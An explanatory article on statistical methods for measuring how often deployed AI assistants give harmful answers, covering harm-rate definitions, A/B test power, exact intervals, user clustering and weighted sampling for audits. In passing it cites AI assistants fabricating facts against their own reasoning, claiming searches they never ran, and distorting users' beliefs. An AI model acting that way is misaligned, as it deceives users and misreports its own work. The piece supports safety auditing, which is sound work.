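# Using the statistics of online experiments to estimate how often deployed AI assistants produce harmful outputs

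## What does it mean to measure a harm rate in live traffic, and what do A/B tests offer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer messages from hundreds of millions of people, and a small share of the answers are harmful. An assistant may help someone plan self-harm, play along with a delusion, or report the result of a search it never ran. Developers test for such failures before release, mostly with prompts they have picked or written to be difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that such tests suit severe risks that seldom arise. But measuring how often an assistant fails with ordinary users requires looking at live traffic, the conversations people have with the product.

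Companies that run websites and apps already measure small effects in live traffic, mainly with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that give different users different versions of a product. Social platforms also sample what their users see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. With AI assistants, both methods have to measure rare events. Some kinds of harmful answer occur a few hundred times per 100,000 responses, while the most serious may occur less than once in ten million.

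### The harm rate as a fraction

A harm rate is a fraction:

harm rate = harmful turns ÷ all turns

A turn here is one response by the assistant to one user message, with the conversation so far as context. Nobody can inspect every turn, so an analyst draws a random sample, has a judge (a person, a language model or another classifier) label each turn as harmful or not, and estimates the harm rate as the fraction labeled harmful. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. They found rates for GPT-5.4 from 3.7 turns per 100,000 for self-harm to 322.3 for fabricated facts.

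The division is easy, but the unit, the definition of harm and the choice of traffic can each move the result severalfold. The effect of the unit is plain in figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress or dependence, once as a share of the users active in a given week and once as a share of messages:

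| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A person counts in the user column after sending one message with the sign in question, while the message column gives such messages as a share of all messages sent that week. The ratio of the columns also shows how concentrated these messages are among users. If the average user sends *n* messages a week, the average affected user sends *n* × (message share ÷ user share) messages with the sign. For psychosis and mania the ratio is about one seventh, so an invented *n* of 35 gives five such messages per affected user. If each of those messages had come from a different person, the user share would be 0.35%. These figures are rough because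 OpenAI rounds to one or two digits. The calculation doesn't work for the suicide row because the user figure includes only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

The best unit depends on the use. The Australian Psychological Society converted the shares of users into numbers of people, 560,000 a week with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These are the figures a health service would want. For judging a model, a rate per turn is more natural because the model produces turns. But OpenAI pointed out in May 2026 that signals of risk can be scattered across many messages, and a harm that builds up slowly may not show in any single response. A rate per conversation can capture such a harm. Rates per turn and per conversation can't be converted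 exactly. If each conversation has ten turns, a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns implies at most 100 per 100,000 conversations, and fewer if some conversations contain several harmful turns.

The measured rate depends just as much on how the harm is defined. Williams and colleagues count a fabricated fact only when the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise, so an honest mistake does not count. A judge without access to that reasoning would need a different definition and would get a different rate.

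The same researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. People may well take their most sensitive questions to temporary chats. If so, the rate in the remaining traffic understates the rate for ChatGPT as a whole, and a larger sample of the same traffic would not correct this.

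### Risky subjects and harmful answers

OpenAI's October figures count how often users raise a risky subject or show signs of distress. They are not harm rates in the sense defined above, because the assistant might answer every one of those messages well. OpenAI reports on the answers separately. In recent traffic, responses that fell short of its guidelines became about 65% less common for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance.

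We can't estimate the rate of bad answers in live traffic by multiplying the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania (0.01%) by the new model's failure rate on an automated test of mental health conversations (8%). That would give 0.8 bad answers per 100,000 messages, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

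The multiplication also leaves out a term. If *s* is the share of messages that are risky, the full expression is

harm rate = *s* × (failure rate on risky messages) + (1 − *s*) × (failure rate on all other messages)

If 0.1% of messages are risky and the assistant answers 5% of them harmfully, 5 of every 100,000 responses are harmful. Answering 1 in 20,000 of the innocuous messages harmfully would double that total.

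Some evidence suggests that the second term is real. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people at Microsoft label 1,250 prompts and their responses separately, on a four-step severity scale. Of the harmful prompts, 89.3% received a less severe response, so counting risky prompts would greatly overstate harm. But 32 of the 141 harmful responses followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe, and a review of only the responses to risky prompts would have missed them. These 32 were mild, with 29 at the lowest harmful level. The results show that the judge has to read the response. The percentages don't estimate rates in live traffic, because annotators wrote the prompts by hand to cover the categories evenly and the researchers switched content filters off.

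### The precedent on social platforms

Social platforms have published a close relative of the harm rate for years. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated share of video views in a quarter that go to videos in breach of its rules, spam excepted. Meta has a similar measure for Facebook and Instagram under the name prevalence, which Meta's *Sharing results* lists among five measures of how it enforces its rules. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write it as

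prevalence = Σ *CⱼYⱼ* ÷ Σ *Cⱼ*

where *Cⱼ* is the number of views that item *j* received in a day, and *Yⱼ* is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. A forbidden video with a million views thus weighs a hundred thousand times as much as one with ten. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, defends this as common sense, since a bad video does more harm the more people watch it.

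Dobi and colleagues argue against relying on complaint counts because users under-report many harms and do not report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence to air quality stations, which sample the air to estimate the concentration of pollutants whatever their source, and argued that prevalence also captures content that nobody detected or reported. Complaints seem even less reliable for AI assistants, because someone who asks for dangerous help and gets it has little reason to object.

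The published levels are similar in magnitude to those of the more common harms in ChatGPT. Barnett, an MIT statistician whose review Google commissioned, gives 0.18% of YouTube views for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. The narrow margins deserve some caution because YouTube states in its FAQ that its intervals do not account for reviewers' mistakes, and Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' work.

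The platforms' own notes show how much such mistakes and definitions can matter. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its violative view rate. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Violent content on Facebook also rose, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% within half a year, but Meta says world events caused that increase.

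Tracking the harm rate over time is therefore a poor way to tell what a product change did. If an assistant's harm rate rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 in the month after an update, the cause may be the update, a change in the users, or a change in the judge. Estimating the rate requires a random sample of turns, but attributing a difference to the new version requires randomly assigning users to versions.

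### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to one of two or more groups, called arms, and serves each arm a different version of the product over the same period. It then compares the arms on some metric. As *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains, random assignment balances every other influence between the arms, so any difference must come from the change to the product or from chance.

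*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a test of an AI search assistant on the Chinese social platform RedNote. The platform put each user's ID through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random, and sorted users into groups by the remainder after division. Each experimental group received 10% of live traffic. Because a user's ID stays the same, each user keeps seeing the same version.

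Suppose now that each arm has 100,000 users, and that 20.0% of them click on a result in arm A and 20.5% in arm B. Chance alone would produce some gap. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a difference between two shares is

√( *p*A(1 − *p*A) ÷ *n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B) ÷ *n*B )

where *p* is the share in each arm and *n* the number of users. Here it comes to 0.18 percentage points. The observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, in this case from 0.15 to 0.85 points. Over many repeated experiments, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This one excludes zero, so the analyst concludes that B gets more clicks.

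That rule produces a false alarm in 5% of tests where the versions are equally good. It can also miss a real difference, and the test's power is the probability of detecting one. Experimenters often aim for a power of 80%, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference they would detect that often. With these two arms, it is about half a percentage point.

Platforms have added variance reduction, sequential testing and guardrail metrics to the basic A/B test. Variance reduction uses data from before the experiment, such as each user's past activity, to remove noise that the new version cannot have caused. Sequential testing adjusts the calculation so that analysts can check the results repeatedly during the test without extra false alarms. *A/B Testing* (2023), a systematic review, lists several papers on both. A guardrail metric is one that a new version must not worsen by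 more than a set margin, even if it improves other metrics.

The RedNote test tracked a safety-related rate, abbreviated BCR, which is close to a guardrail. The paper reports large gains in engagement and a BCR that remained "at a minimal level". That level is reassuring, but the description is much less informative about whether BCR differed between the two arms, since a rate can double and still be minimal.

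### Clicks, revenue and harm

The same test is far weaker when it counts harmful turns instead of clicks. Suppose each arm contains 100,000 turns, with 10 harmful ones in A and 15 in B. The harm rate is 50% higher in B, but the standard error of the difference is 5 per 100,000, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +15 per 100,000. This result is consistent with both no change and a serious increase in harm. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats turns as independent when turns by the same user tend to be similar.

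More traffic would narrow the interval, but traffic is the first thing experimenters run short of. Adding traffic also carries a risk that tests on clicks don't, because if version B is worse, each additional user assigned to it faces a higher chance of harm for the sake of the measurement.

Labels are scarce too. A server log records a click or a purchase automatically, but a person or a model has to read and judge a response. YouTube's reviewers check thousands of sampled views a day, and Barnett uses a figure of 4,000. At a violation rate of 0.18%, a simple random sample of that size contains about seven violations. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured for self-harm, labelling 4,000 turns a day would find about one case a week. Labelling is also easier for YouTube because one verdict on a video holds for all its views, whereas an assistant writes a new answer nearly every time.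 Language models have made labels much cheaper, and Dobi and colleagues report that using them cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold. But when harms are rare, false positives can far outnumber true cases even if the false-positive rate is low.

Harms also vary in severity much more than clicks do, but a single harm rate counts them all equally. Of the 141 harmful responses that Hu and colleagues found, 95 were of low severity, 39 medium and 7 high. A new model that produced half as many low-severity responses but twice as many high-severity ones would still reduce the total by more than a quarter, to about 100. A developer can track a separate rate for severe cases, but these are so rare that a difference between 7 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

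## How much traffic does it take to measure a rare rate or detect a change in it?

Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer in 5 of every 100,000 turns, a little more often than Williams and colleagues found for self-harm. If *p* is the harm rate, a random sample of *n* turns contains about *np* harmful ones. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), and with *p* this small, 1 − *p* is practically 1. Dividing by *p* gives the error as a fraction of the rate:

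relative standard error ≈ √(*p* ÷ *n*) ÷ *p* = 1 ÷ √(*np*)

The relative precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of harmful turns in the sample. The harmless turns matter only because someone has to review them to find the harmful ones. A hundred harmful turns give a relative standard error of 10%, whether they come from ten thousand turns or a billion.

Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, argue that an interval for a rare event is only meaningful if it is narrow compared with the rate itself. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would be excellent for a click rate of 20% and useless for a harm rate of 0.005%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend planning for a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate. For a 95% interval, a relative margin of *e* takes (1.96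 ÷ *e*)² events:

| Margin of error | Harmful turns needed | Turns at 5 per 100,000 | Turns at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 310,000 | 150 million |
| ±20% | 96 | 1.9 million | 960 million |
| ±10% | 384 | 7.7 million | 3.8 billion |

The same sample can therefore measure the rate of one harm precisely and another only roughly. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured, their sample of about 700,000 turns contains some 2,260 cases of fabricated facts, which gives a margin of error of ±4% of the rate. For self-harm, it contains 26 cases and the margin is ±38%.

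Setting the number of turns in advance requires guessing the rate. Bai and Lam also analyse sampling until a fixed number of harmful turns has been observed, which sets the precision in advance but not the duration. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, observing 100 harmful turns takes about 2 million turns, and at 1 in 10 million it takes about a billion.

### Comparing two arms

Detecting a change in a rate takes more data than measuring the rate, because both arms contribute noise and the difference between them is usually smaller than the rate itself. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference scatters around the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger,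 or 2.80 in total.

With *n* turns in each arm and an average rate of *p̄*, the standard error of the difference is √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ÷ *n*). Setting the true difference *δ* equal to 2.80 of these and solving for *n* gives the formula that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, list for yes-or-no outcomes:

*n* per arm = 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *δ*²

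Detecting a 20% rise, from 5 to 6 harmful turns per 100,000, takes about 8.6 million turns per arm, given an average rate of 5.5 per 100,000 and a difference *δ* of 1 per 100,000. A common rule of thumb, 16 times the variance divided by *δ*², gives 8 million because it uses only the old version's variance. For a doubling, from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the full formula gives about 470,000 turns per arm. The rule of thumb gives 320,000, which is too few because the variance in the worse arm doubles along with the rate.

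If the new rate is (1 + *r*) times the old one, the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 7.85 × (2 + *r*) ÷ (*r*²*p*). Multiplying by *p* gives the number of harmful turns to expect in the old version's arm, and this number is the same for every rare harm:

| Rise to detect | Harmful turns expected in the old version's arm | Turns per arm at 5 per 100,000 | Turns per arm at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
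| 20% | 432 | 8.6 million | 4.3 billion |
| 50% | 78 | 1.6 million | 785 million |
| 100% | 24 | 470,000 | 235 million |

Advertisers plan the same way. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) computes how many purchases or other conversions the control group must produce, then divides by the conversion rate to get the size of the audience. But it assumes a conversion rate of 5%, a thousand times the harm rate in the example.

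A large assistant may well have 17 million turns to spare for the two arms, but a judge has to read all of them. Dobi and colleagues describe an automated pipeline at Pinterest that processes more than a million items a day. At a million a day, reading the 17 million turns would take about 17 days, and reading enough to detect a doubling from a rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 470 days.

Dobi and colleagues also report that, in one policy area, Pinterest can detect a change as small as 6% from one week to the next with 50,000 labels a day. A simple random sample of that size could do this only if about 1.2% of views were of content that broke the policy. If the rate were 5 per 100,000, a rise would have to be about 120% to be detected with the same number of labels. Pinterest deliberately oversamples risky content and keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so it's unclear how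 much of its sensitivity comes from better sampling and how much from violations being more common.

### Intervals for a handful of events

The calculations so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats the count of harmful turns as if it followed a bell curve. This fails when there are few harmful turns, for two reasons. The distribution of a small count is lopsided because the count can't fall below zero. The analyst also estimates the standard error from the count itself, so a sample that happens to contain too few harmful turns gives both too low a rate and too small a margin of error.

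McGrath and Burke consider a sample of 2,400 observations when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate only 21% of the time, because most such samples contain no events and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the interval's coverage is erratic in far more cases than statisticians had realized, and that the textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

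An exact interval avoids the approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count that high or higher would have a probability of 2.5%. For rare events the binomial distribution is almost identical to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count, so one table serves for samples of any size. Dividing its entries by the number of turns gives the limits for the rate:

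| Harmful turns observed | Normal approximation | Exact (Poisson) | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 to 13.5 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 3.8 to 15.1 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 20.7 to 42.2 |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses exact intervals and reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of a fine-tuned model. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, a more than fourfold range.

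The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a prior distribution that is equivalent to having already seen half a harmful turn and half a harmless one. The corresponding point estimate for *K* harmful turns among *N* is

(*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1)

Williams and colleagues apply this smoothing to their counts because they compare rates as ratios, and a ratio to zero has no finite value. The ratio to a smoothed zero depends heavily on the added half. If one version produces no harmful turns and another produces two in a sample of equal size, the second version's estimated rate is five times the first's under Jeffreys smoothing, but three times under Laplace smoothing, which adds a whole turn of each kind.

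Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval or Wilson's, which computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. Bai and Lam prefer the exact interval when the stated confidence has to be guaranteed, although it is wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke estimate that the exact interval requires about 40% more data when planning for a margin of ±40%. They also find that the common methods perform similarly once the margin is below 50% of the rate, which takes about 15 events. For harm rates, the exact interval seems the better default because its extra width raises the upper limit, which makes underestimating the rate less likely.

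### When no harmful turn appears

A sample with no harmful turns still limits how high the rate can be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* turns are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so the upper 95% bound is

*p* < 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Its 3 is slightly lower than the 3.7 in the table because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation with no recorded complications is safe.

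If 700,000 turns contain no case of some harm, its rate is below 1 in 233,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million turns without a case. One case would raise the bound by more than half, to 4.7 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of turns. Even if there were no cases in 30 million turns, a service that produces a billion answers a day could still be producing up to 100 harmful ones daily.

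*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an AI agent. If 150 in a row lead the agent into no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should lead it into one. The paper requires that the number of conversations be fixed in advance, because checking after each one makes the 95% confidence level only approximate, and that the count start again when the mix of tasks changes. The second condition is hard to meet for an assistant in daily use. A new version of the model would presumably restart the count too.

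A Bayesian analysis can use the old model's record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for a prior that contains whatever the analyst already knows. They point out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when the count is zero. With a uniform prior, for example, the upper 95% bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, the same as the rule of three, but with the Jeffreys prior it is 1.9 ÷ *n*. They also warn that a bound chosen to be conservative can have the opposite effect when someone uses it in further calculations. But the stronger a prior based on the old model is, the more new evidence it takes to show that the new model is worse.

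### How common must a new misbehaviour be before an audit finds it?

A developer can count only the harms it has thought to define, so Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to search GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. Before looking at that traffic, they preregistered both the hypothesis that no new kind occurred above a detectable rate and the method for calculating that rate.

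They assumed that the audit would notice any type of misbehaviour with at least 10 occurrences in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types and allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. The threshold is then the rate *θ* at which

Pr[ fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns ] = 0.005

An expected count of 10 is too low, because a type with that expected count would occur fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples by chance. An expected count of 20 reduces that risk to 0.5%. Over 700,000 turns, that is a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 turns (20 ÷ 700,000).

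The threshold depends much more on how many examples are needed to recognise a new type than on how many new types there might be. Allowing for 100 types instead of 10 raises it only to 3.4 per 100,000. If one example were enough, the threshold would fall to 0.8 per 100,000, and if 30 were needed, it would rise to 6.6.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the audit catches every type of misbehaviour that occurs more than 10 times, and there is little evidence for this. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught one earlier misbehaviour before release, but they call this limited evidence because that behaviour was relatively common. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, a new type with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000 is unlikely, but rarer ones may exist.

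The threshold also applies to each type separately. Ten undiscovered types at 2.5 per 100,000 each would total 25 per 100,000, more than the measured rate of most known kinds of disallowed content. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the combined probability of all failure types that testing has not yet revealed. To check the bound, it draws repeated samples of 3,000 from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, a population for which the true combined probability can be computed exactly.

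### Many turns from the same user

All these sample sizes assume that turns are independent, which they are not when one person contributes many of them. Suppose arm A has 10 harmful turns and arm B, of equal size, has 30. If the turns were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √40, or 6.3, and a gap of 20 would be strong evidence against B. But if 20 of B's harmful turns came from a single user and every other affected user had one, those 20 turns were all assigned to B together, when that user was randomized. The variance is therefore estimated by squaring each user's total before adding, which gives 20 × 1² + 20² = 420 and a standard error of 20.5. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 20.

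This is why the variance has to be computed at the level of randomisation, in this case the user. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the variance for the simple case in which every user contributes *m* turns. Compared with independent turns, it is larger by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between turns by the same user. Each turn counts as an independent observation when *ρ* is zero, but as *ρ* rises each additional turn from the same user adds less information, until at 1 only the number of users matters. With 50 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Detecting a 20% rise then takes about 30 million turns per arm instead of 8.6 million, from roughly 600,000 users.

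Even a correlation of 0.05 implies that a rare harm is strongly concentrated among a few users. The correlation is roughly the chance that another turn by the same user is harmful, given that one is. At a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, a correlation of 0.05 could mean that one user in a thousand receives harmful answers 5% of the time and everyone else receives none. The term (*m* − 1)*ρ* is then the number of further harmful turns to expect from a user who has had one. If harmful answers were as concentrated as the signs of psychosis in the earlier example, with five per affected user each week, the design effect would be at least five.

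Real users differ widely in how much they write, so Deng and colleagues consider the simple formula of limited practical value. They recommend the delta method, which treats the harm rate as a ratio of two averages, harmful turns per user and turns per user. Its variance is approximately

(1 ÷ *kN̄*²) × [ Var(*S*) − 2*R* Cov(*S*, *N*) + *R*² Var(*N*) ]

where *k* is the number of users, *S* and *N* are a user's harmful turns and total turns, *N̄* is the average of *N*, and *R* is the harm rate. Economists usually reach for cluster-robust standard errors instead, and Deng, Lu and Qin (2021), in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator*, show that the two approaches agree.

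Zhou and colleagues, who work at Apple, found that experimenters often use the delta method to analyse a test but still plan its size as if the observations were independent. One experiment needed four weeks, although the standard formula had given one. In a simulation with sessions instead of turns, planning with too few users raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 11.4%. They also point out that the variance per user depends on the length of the test, because a longer test collects more sessions from each person. A two-week test should therefore be planned using two weeks of historical data.

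Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because days resemble each other. Dobi and colleagues multiply the variance of a seven-day average by a factor that depends on the correlation between days. If every pair of days in the week had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 60% higher than if the days were independent.

A developer with enough users can avoid most of the loss from clustering by labelling few turns from each. The design effect depends on the number of labelled turns per user, so a random sample of 700,000 turns from hundreds of millions of people loses almost no precision. This is harder in an A/B test. Labelling one turn per user would reduce the labels needed to detect a 20% rise from 30 million per arm to 8.6 million, but each arm would need 8.6 million users instead of 600,000, and the users in one arm would be using a version that may be more harmful.

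## How can a limited number of labels be spent where harm is likely without biasing the estimate?

At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge reading 20,000 randomly chosen turns will find two harmful ones on average. One remedy is to run a lightweight classifier over all the traffic and have the judge read only what it flags. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade, built at Microsoft to detect responses that put users at psychological risk. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the cascade needed 97.1% fewer calls to the judge than direct judging.

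Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, screened 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in a similar way. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The larger model never rates the others, so estimates based on its ratings alone are about 10% too low. This shortfall may differ between kinds of harm and change over time, so a fixed correction may not work. The kept conversations contain no information about the shortfall, so the larger model also has to rate some of the discarded ones.

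### Weighting by the chance of selection

Health researchers have the same problem when a diagnosis takes a long interview. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, a study of depression in early pregnancy, planned to interview 54% of the women who screened positive on a short questionnaire and 6% of those who screened negative. Each interviewed woman who screened positive then represents 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9 women, and each who screened negative represents about 17. Weighting the interviews by these numbers corrects for the large excess of depressed women among those interviewed.

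For an assistant, a cheap classifier first gives every turn a risk score. The analyst converts the scores into selection probabilities, draws a sample, has the judge label it, and weights each label by the inverse of its turn's probability. If there are *N* turns in total and *m* draws, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

estimated harm rate = (1 ÷ *m*) × Σ *Yᵢ* ÷ (*N pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that a single draw picks turn *i*, and *Yᵢ* is 1 if the turn is harmful and 0 if not. With uniform sampling, every *pᵢ* is 1 ÷ *N* and the formula gives the harmful fraction of the sample. A turn that is ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much.

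This estimate is unbiased because each turn adds *Yᵢ* ÷ *N* to it on average, and the sum of these averages over all turns is the true harm rate. A draw picks a turn with probability *pᵢ* and then adds *Yᵢ* ÷ (*N pᵢ*), so *pᵢ* cancels when the two are multiplied. The cancellation works for any set of probabilities as long as none of them is zero. A harmful turn with no chance of selection adds nothing, however large the sample, so harmful turns that were not flagged are missed when the judge reads only flagged turns.

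The risk score can therefore be badly wrong without biasing the result. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku flags 12% of the non-toxic news comments that contain no "you", but 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with depth, while human labels show a slight decline. Their method uses the model's scores to choose which comments people label and to predict the labels of the rest, then uses the human labels to correct the predictions. They prove that such estimates are unbiased whatever scores the model gives, even if the scores are chosen to mislead the audit using knowledge of the correct labels.

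A bad score does cost precision, because it produces very unequal weights. Kish's formula is a common measure of the loss:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ *aᵢ*)² ÷ Σ *aᵢ*², with *aᵢ* = 1 ÷ *pᵢ*

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If one weight among 10,000 is as large as all the others together, it is about 4. The formula uses only the weights, so it accounts for the precision lost through unequal sampling but not the benefit of finding more harmful turns.

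### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, each item gets a sampling weight

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*)

where *C* is the number of views the item received that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant *ε* keeps items with very low scores in the running, and items without a score, such as new uploads, get a typical one. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect the selection. In production both are 1.

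The system draws the sample in one pass through the logs. For each item with weight *w*, it picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes −log(*U*) ÷ *w*, then keeps the *m* items with the smallest results. A language model labels these items, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Pinterest launches a metric only once the model's results are close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. People continue to check a random part of the sample after that, because labelling mistakes can badly distort the estimated rate of a rare event. Meta has also begun using AI tools to measure prevalence.

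Since prevalence is a share of views, the estimator is a ratio:

estimated prevalence = Σ (*CᵢYᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*) ÷ Σ (*Cᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

With both exponents at 1, the views cancel, so each sampled item's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (*s* + *ε*). An item with a score of 0.9 gets about a ninth of the weight of one with a score of 0.1.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of *γ* in a simulation with 10,000 labels. When *γ* rose from 0 to 1, the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9% and the confidence interval became about 46% narrower. Raising *γ* to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. But at 4 the interval was 2.9 times wider than at 1, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations. At that setting, an item with a score of 0.8 is about 56,000 times as likely to be picked, per view, as one with a score of 0.05. When a low-scoring item is picked, its weight far exceeds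 the others, so the effective sample size was only about 100 items, or 1% of the labels.

How much more often to sample high-scoring items depends on what the score means. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the best rule for estimating an average: sample each item in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error of its predicted label. If the prediction is always "harmless", this is the square root of the probability of harm, so a turn that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be picked only 10 times as often. If the score were a calibrated probability, the best exponent would be about ½. Higher exponents work better in Pinterest's simulation because its scores are not probabilities, and the odds of a violation rise with the 4.5th power of *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

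Scores also become less accurate as content changes. In the simulation, severe deterioration (*γ* = 1) cut the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 0.8% and widened the interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The estimator divides by the probabilities actually used for sampling, so a stale score wastes labels on harmless items without shifting the average estimate. Kish's effective sample size barely changed, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found. When Pinterest updates the score model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree.

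In production, risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence itself confidential, but its other figures imply a minimum:

| Policy area | Increase in violations found | Labels per day | Minimum detectable effect | Lowest possible prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% | about 0.2% |
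| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% | about 0.05% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% | about 0.8% |

The minimum detectable effects are week-to-week changes relative to the average. The last column assumes that all violations in the sample count equally, because no other weighting can make the relative error smaller. Detecting a 5% change in area C takes at least 900 violations among the 10,000 daily labels, or 9%. Risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 10.8 times, so violations must make up at least 0.8% of views. Even in area B, they must be about five times as common as 1 in 10,000 views.

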